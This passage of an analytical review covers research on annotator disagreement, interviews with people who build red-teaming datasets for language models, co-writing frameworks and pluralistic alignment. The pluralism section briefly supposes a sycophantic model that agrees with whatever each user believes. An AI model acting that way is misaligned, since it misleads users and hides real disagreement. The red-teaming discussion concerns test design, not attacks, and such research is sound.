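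Results from the 2025 Learning with Disagreements contest are more mixed. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report that the winning team's language model improved a lot when given examples of each annotator's past votes, but negligibly when given demographics. Another team's RoBERTa model did benefit from demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in training, so it is unclear from the contest whether that benefit would extend to new people.

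Predicting how individual annotators would vote was hard, even with their past votes. On irony, the winner was wrong about 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer.

At least one study conflicts with these results. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and others in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while ID numbers made them worse than predictions from text alone. Orlikowski's group suggests that differences in the datasets or models may explain the conflict, but nobody has established which.

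Information closer to a person's opinions seems to explain disagreement better than demographics do. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used a language model to turn examples of a person's ratings into a description of that person's values. These descriptions were more informative than demographics on four of five datasets. Using both generally worked best, so demographics still added some information.

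### Predicting a text's disagreement

Wan, Kim and Kang could reply that most of these tests don't apply to their work, which predicted how much a group would disagree about a text, not how any one person would label it. Demographics might help predict a group's disagreement even if they don't help predict individual labels.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, provide the best support for this reply. They treat each vote as the sum of a general reaction to the text, a shift associated with the annotator's demographics, and a personal remainder that demographics can't explain. If a model predicts the average vote of n people, then under some simplifying assumptions:

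expected squared error = error in the predictable part + σ²/n

Here σ² is the variance of the personal remainder. The remainder can hide any improvement from demographics when there is only one person, but it mostly averages out over 80 people.

Their results fit this account. Across three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. When they prompted language models to reason about annotators' demographics, balanced accuracy on individual votes rose only from 58.7% to 58.8%. But when they averaged the predictions for each text, the mean squared error against the average of the annotators' actual votes fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

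Some of that improvement may not come from knowledge about groups. A model given only the text will tend to produce similar answers for different annotators, so its average will tend to be too close to 0 or 1. Giving it varied profiles produces varied answers, which could bring the average closer to the truth even if the profiles were wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that was given the demographics but did not reason about them. It predicted no demographic shift for the vast majority of votes, yet its MSE was 0.132, nearly as good. Shuffling the profiles, as in the 2023 toxicity study, would show how much of the gain depends on correct profiles.

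The reply also supports the 2023 experiment less than it supports the general idea. SBIC has only three votes per post, so much of the individual variation that demographics don't explain remains. And the successful setup gave the model only one annotator's profile.

The example of older and younger annotators shows how little one annotator's profile should help predict disagreement. If three people from that pool judge the post, they will disagree about 70% of the time. If one of them is known to be older, the chance is about 72%, and if one is known to be younger, it is about 68%. Knowing this would reduce the MSE of a well-calibrated prediction by about 0.2%. Even if 80% of older annotators and 10% of younger ones objected to the post, the reduction would be less than 1%. Wan, Kim and Kang reported a reduction of about 60% on SBIC, which is much easier to explain if copies of the same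 posts appeared in both training and test data.

Group differences do support one of their practical aims, recruiting more varied annotators. In the example, a project that hired only younger people would conclude that 30% of annotators object to the post, when 37.5% of the whole pool does. A project can avoid that mistake by recruiting from both groups, without a model that predicts anyone's vote.

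## Interviews, frameworks and workshops: who judges an AI system

Before annotators can disagree about whether a text is harmful, someone has to choose the texts and decide what counts as harm. Wan and joint lead author Adriana Alvarado Garcia, with colleagues, interviewed people who make these choices for red teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts that test whether a language model will produce harmful output.

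### Twenty-two people who build the tests

The researchers searched Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two sites where people share datasets and research, and found 107 suitable candidates. They ranked the candidates by how often others had downloaded, starred or cited their work, then invited 76. Twenty-two accepted. Twelve of them had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students, one was still in high school, and all had a background in computer science. Each talked for 40 to 60 minutes, mostly about their own published work.

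Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through practically endless possible prompts for the ones that make a model fail. They judged their work by the prompts' success rate, coverage and variety. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content, much like classifying hate speech, with harm labels fixed in advance and F1 as the measure. The search approach also requires a definition of harm, because counting successes involves deciding which outputs are harmful.

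Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to participants' training, associating search with reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and detection with NLP. Their table of participants doesn't fit this very well. Only two people list reinforcement learning as their expertise, and three of the five who list NLP were searchers.

Participants who reused datasets tended to inherit the definitions of harm built into them. One described using an "inherited definition of toxicity" from an earlier paper. Another sampled prompts from a popular test set, and so adopted its creators' view of what a model should refuse. A third kept only prompts that automated safety tools had flagged. The habit may be more common than the division of participants into creators and reusers suggests, because several of the examples come from people the researchers list as creators.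 But some participants objected to what they inherited. One removed 100 copyright prompts from a dataset because he disagreed with their labels.

Creating a dataset from scratch leaves the same decisions to a different small group. To test how models respond to social stigmas, one participant's team asked people about stigmas and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

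Another participant, a foreign researcher, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Suppose he had asked one annotator from each country, and both had applied their local law. They would have disagreed even though both were right. A third annotator would break the tie, but the label would then depend on where she came from. Recording the country beside the label is an easy remedy for this disagreement. It is harder to know what to do about an annotator who thinks cannabis is harmful whatever the law says.

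Only eight of the 22 participants used human judges at any stage, and most participants had no particular criteria for choosing annotators. Many relied on language models or other automated classifiers, largely because of scale; one had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming, although one said that only a professional could tell whether certain dangerous answers were accurate.

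The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, but such a small group of volunteers can't show how common they are. The sample is especially small for industry, where only three of the 16 people invited took part. The interviews therefore don't rule out that some company red teams, which often work in confidence, consult outside experts.

The researchers conclude that practitioners overlook the context in which people use a model, how a whole conversation develops, and the needs of particular users such as teenagers. They recommend designing tests around specific communities and defining harms with experts in the relevant field. These recommendations seem sensible, but the interviews can't show that the inherited definitions caused anyone to miss a harm. A fairly direct test would be to give the same outputs to people applying an inherited definition and to a group of users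 such as teenagers, and see which harms only the second group noticed.

### Users, labourers and co-writers

Wan had already worked on people's roles in language technology in general. Wan, Etori and colleagues (2022), in *User or Labor*, observed that researchers who write about humans working with machines may have two quite different people in mind. A user has goals that the machine serves, while a labourer serves the machine's goals. The researchers reviewed 33 papers on interactive language systems and asked who starts each interaction, who ends it and who benefits. They arrived at four relationships:

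| Relationship | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human teacher, machine learner | A person demonstrates a task, the machine imitates it, and the person checks the result | Annotators label documents until a tool has enough examples to label the rest |
| Machine-leading | The machine starts, people correct it, and it improves | A system picks out names in a text for people to identify |
| Human-leading | A person starts, the machine makes suggestions, and the person chooses | A writer asks for story suggestions and decides which to keep |
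| Collaborators | Either one starts and the other responds | One player gives hints and the other guesses the word |

They suggest using the framework to catch bad designs. For example, someone who writes "ain't" on purpose is leading the interaction, so a writing assistant that automatically corrects the word takes over the writer's decision.

The categories are harder to apply than the table suggests. At least two systems, one for classifying documents and one for reviewing medical reports, are under one heading in the paper's table and another in its text. One category is defined as collaboration in which neither side explicitly benefits, but its examples include a rumour-checking service that made journalists more productive and improved the classifier. The researchers had hoped to link types of interaction to outcomes such as efficiency and creativity, but they couldn't establish any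 causal relationship. It is therefore untested whether a team that used the framework would build a better system.

Wan, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *CoCo Matrix*, looked more closely at one kind of interaction, writing with an AI system. They wanted to describe what the writer and the system each contribute, which is hard to recover from the finished text. They borrowed two measures from information theory:

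entropy: H(X) = −Σ P(xᵢ) log P(xᵢ)

information gain: IG(T, a) = H(T) − H(T | a)

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a story could continue in four equally likely ways, its entropy is 2 bits (using logarithms to base 2). If a new paragraph rules out two of them, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the information gain is 1 bit. In the matrix, entropy stands for how varied and unpredictable the writing is, and information gain stands for how much new content reduces a reader's uncertainty. Each can be high or low, which gives four kinds of co-writing:

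| Entropy | Information gain | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The writer plans and the system produces text | TaleBrush writes a story from a prompt, a character's name and a line showing the character's fortunes |
| High | Low | The writer supplies a starting point and the system offers variations | Metaphoria suggests metaphors for a keyword |
| Low | High | The system suggests directions and the writer turns them into prose | Sparks generates sentences to inspire science writers |
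| Low | Low | The system gives feedback and the writer revises | A tool highlights claims so that writers can evaluate their own arguments |

The researchers sorted 34 published systems this way and put 16 in the first group. They think the third group, in which the system generates ideas and the person writes, is promising and under-explored.

The matrix applies entropy to the writing and information gain to the reader. If both described the same uncertainty, low entropy could not be combined with high information gain, because new information can't remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with. Calculating the two would require specifying which possibilities to count and how likely each one is. Wan and her co-authors sorted the systems by reading papers about them, not by calculating either quantity from people's drafts. It remains to be tested whether the numbers would match the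 categories, or whether writers would recognize their own contributions in them.

In the third conceptual paper, *Leveraging the Strengths of Qualitative Analysis to Improve Data Annotation* (2024), Wan and Gao return to annotation and recommend borrowing three habits from qualitative analysis, the social scientists' tradition of coding interviews by hand. Annotators could discuss their disagreements, as in Revolt, a crowdsourcing system that uses disagreements to find ambiguous concepts. Researchers could refine the labels during annotation, for instance by asking experts to explain how similar categories differ. They could also use several levels of labels, as one team did to capture clinical reasoning in health records. Wan and Gao report no experiment of their own.

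Their longer 2025 paper, *From Noise to Nuance*, adds an imagined example based on a red teaming dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which workers chose the more harmful of two model responses. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Wan and colleagues imagine a social worker, a lawyer and a journalist comparing two explanations of credit card fraud. The social worker and the lawyer object to the more detailed explanation, while the journalist objects to the other one because it carries no warning. A vote alone would show a 2 to 1 split but not that the journalist had a different concern.

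They suggest collecting such reasons by paying annotators extra for interpretations, letting them add their own labels, and asking about their values and experiences as well as their demographics. They also suggest that the research team try the task first to anticipate how people might interpret it.

Wan and her co-authors argue that a language model could easily replace the bare vote but not the interpretations. Their example can't show this, because they invented the interpretations, and a language model could write something similar. A better reason to ask a real lawyer is that her answer is evidence of what at least one lawyer thinks. Wan and her co-authors also suggest that a small, rich dataset might be as useful as a large one. To test this, someone would have to spend the same budget on each and compare the resulting models.

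### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Developers who keep annotators' different judgements still have to decide what a model should do with them. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways for a system to represent diverse values. To compare them, suppose someone asks a model what the law on cannabis should be, in a country where 60% of adults would legalize it, 30% would allow it only as medicine and 10% would ban it.

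A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Here the model would probably explain all three positions in one response.

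Steerable pluralism means the model can faithfully adopt a chosen perspective. If a user asks for a libertarian answer, the model gives one that follows from libertarian principles, and it can do the same for a religious tradition or another political philosophy.

A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a particular population would:

P(model gives answer y to question x) = share of population G who would give answer y to question x

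If 1,000 people each asked the distributional model our cannabis question once, about 600 would be told that it should be legal and about 100 that the country should ban it. That would help someone piloting a survey, but it would be a strange way to give advice, since each person would get one opinion more or less at random. The Overton model gives everyone the same balanced answer, so it would fail the distributional test.

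Three or five annotators per text are too few to measure distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues suggest comparing models with censuses or opinion polls, which have far more respondents per question. They also report early evidence that standard alignment training may make models less distributionally pluralistic.

Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad choice produces false balance. For steerable pluralism, someone has to decide which perspectives users may choose, and broad ones, such as a whole nationality, invite stereotypes. Distributional pluralism requires a population to match, and it isn't clear which one is right for a general chatbot. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless developers exclude them.

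Researchers have since built systems along these lines. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to present several perspectives, and *VISPA* (2026) reports gains on all three forms without further training. But *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) identifies a gap in the definitions. If a model agreed with whatever each user believes, its answers could cover a wide range of views overall without any user encountering disagreement.

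### The workshops

Wan has helped organize two workshops on this subject. The first was on 14 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* page lists nine organizers, including Dongyeop Kang, a co-author of Wan's 2023 paper on predicting disagreement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a keynote.

One of the accepted papers shows why annotation disagreement matters to the people who train chatbots. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train the chatbot. A standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B and assumes:

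P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two-thirds of people prefer A, a reward model's scores should differ by about 0.69. If nearly everyone prefers A, the gap should be much larger, but majority labels hide that difference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that standard reward models fail to tell such cases apart. They sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and concluded that most conflict with the assumption that disagreement is noise.

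The second workshop was at ICML, another machine learning conference, in Seoul on 11 July 2026. It also had nine organizers. Wan, Kang, Maarten Sap and Amy Zhang returned from the first, and the new organizers included Taylor Sorensen, the *Roadmap*'s lead author. On its page *Pluralistic Alignment @ ICML 2026 Workshop* (2026), the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop invited papers on philosophy, machine learning, human-computer interaction, social science, policy and applications. "Methods for handling annotation disagreements" was one of three machine learning topics, along with training algorithms and ways of evaluating pluralistic systems. One social science topic was what to do when a pluralistic system represents values that offend some cultural groups.

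The call is a joint document that invites work on these questions without answering them. A paper on resolving annotation disagreements would fit the topic as well as one on preserving them, so the call is not evidence of Wan's own position.

### Can pluralism hide a single set of values?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh presented a serious objection at the 2024 workshop. In *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), she warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial pluralism disguises a system that follows one set of values. The organizers of the 2026 workshop invited her to speak.

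Suppose a company asks 10,000 people in 50 countries whether its chatbot should be formal or friendly, and lets each user choose. A few employees decide how the chatbot will answer questions about abortion, religion and war. The company could truthfully advertise that thousands of people worldwide had shaped its chatbot, even though they had no influence on anything they were likely to disagree about strongly.

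Kasirzadeh separates two levels of choice. At the first, developers decide what they mean by values, whose values to collect, how to measure them and how to combine them when they conflict. The second is about who has legitimate authority to make those decisions, and by what process. In a talk that October, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), she said developers often make the first kind of choice somewhat arbitrarily and leave their assumptions about the second unstated.

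The *Roadmap* came out months before Kasirzadeh's paper but contains the beginnings of a reply to it. Sorensen and colleagues admit that someone has to choose the reasonable answers, the permitted perspectives and the population, and they recommend comparing models with clearly specified groups. If a company says that its model matches the opinions of American adults, outsiders can check the claim and object that the company has left out everyone else, neither of which they can do with a vague claim to represent "diverse perspectives".

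I think this answers only half of the objection. Precise definitions make it harder to disguise the first kind of choice, but they don't give anyone the authority to make it. Engelmann and Movva (2025), in *LLMs’ Pluralistic Compatibility*, distinguish pluralism in how people develop a model from pluralism in the values it expresses. The three forms in the *Roadmap* all concern the values a model expresses. A single team could write the list of reasonable answers and still produce a model that passed the Overton test.

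Checking a model's outputs may not even reveal which values it applies. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how closely models follow different organizations' ways of making decisions. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process reached about equally accurate final decisions.

Kasirzadeh also argues that treating pluralism as a universally good approach contradicts pluralism itself. This seems too strong, because someone can consistently believe that every AI system should accommodate different values and that there are many legitimate ways to do it. Her argument does apply to anyone who insists on one method for everybody, but Sorensen and colleagues recommend different forms of pluralism for different uses.

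She proposes that developers publish "value cards" based on the parts of her framework. For a red teaming dataset, the card might name the people who defined harm, explain why they were the ones to decide, and state which country's cannabis law they had in mind.
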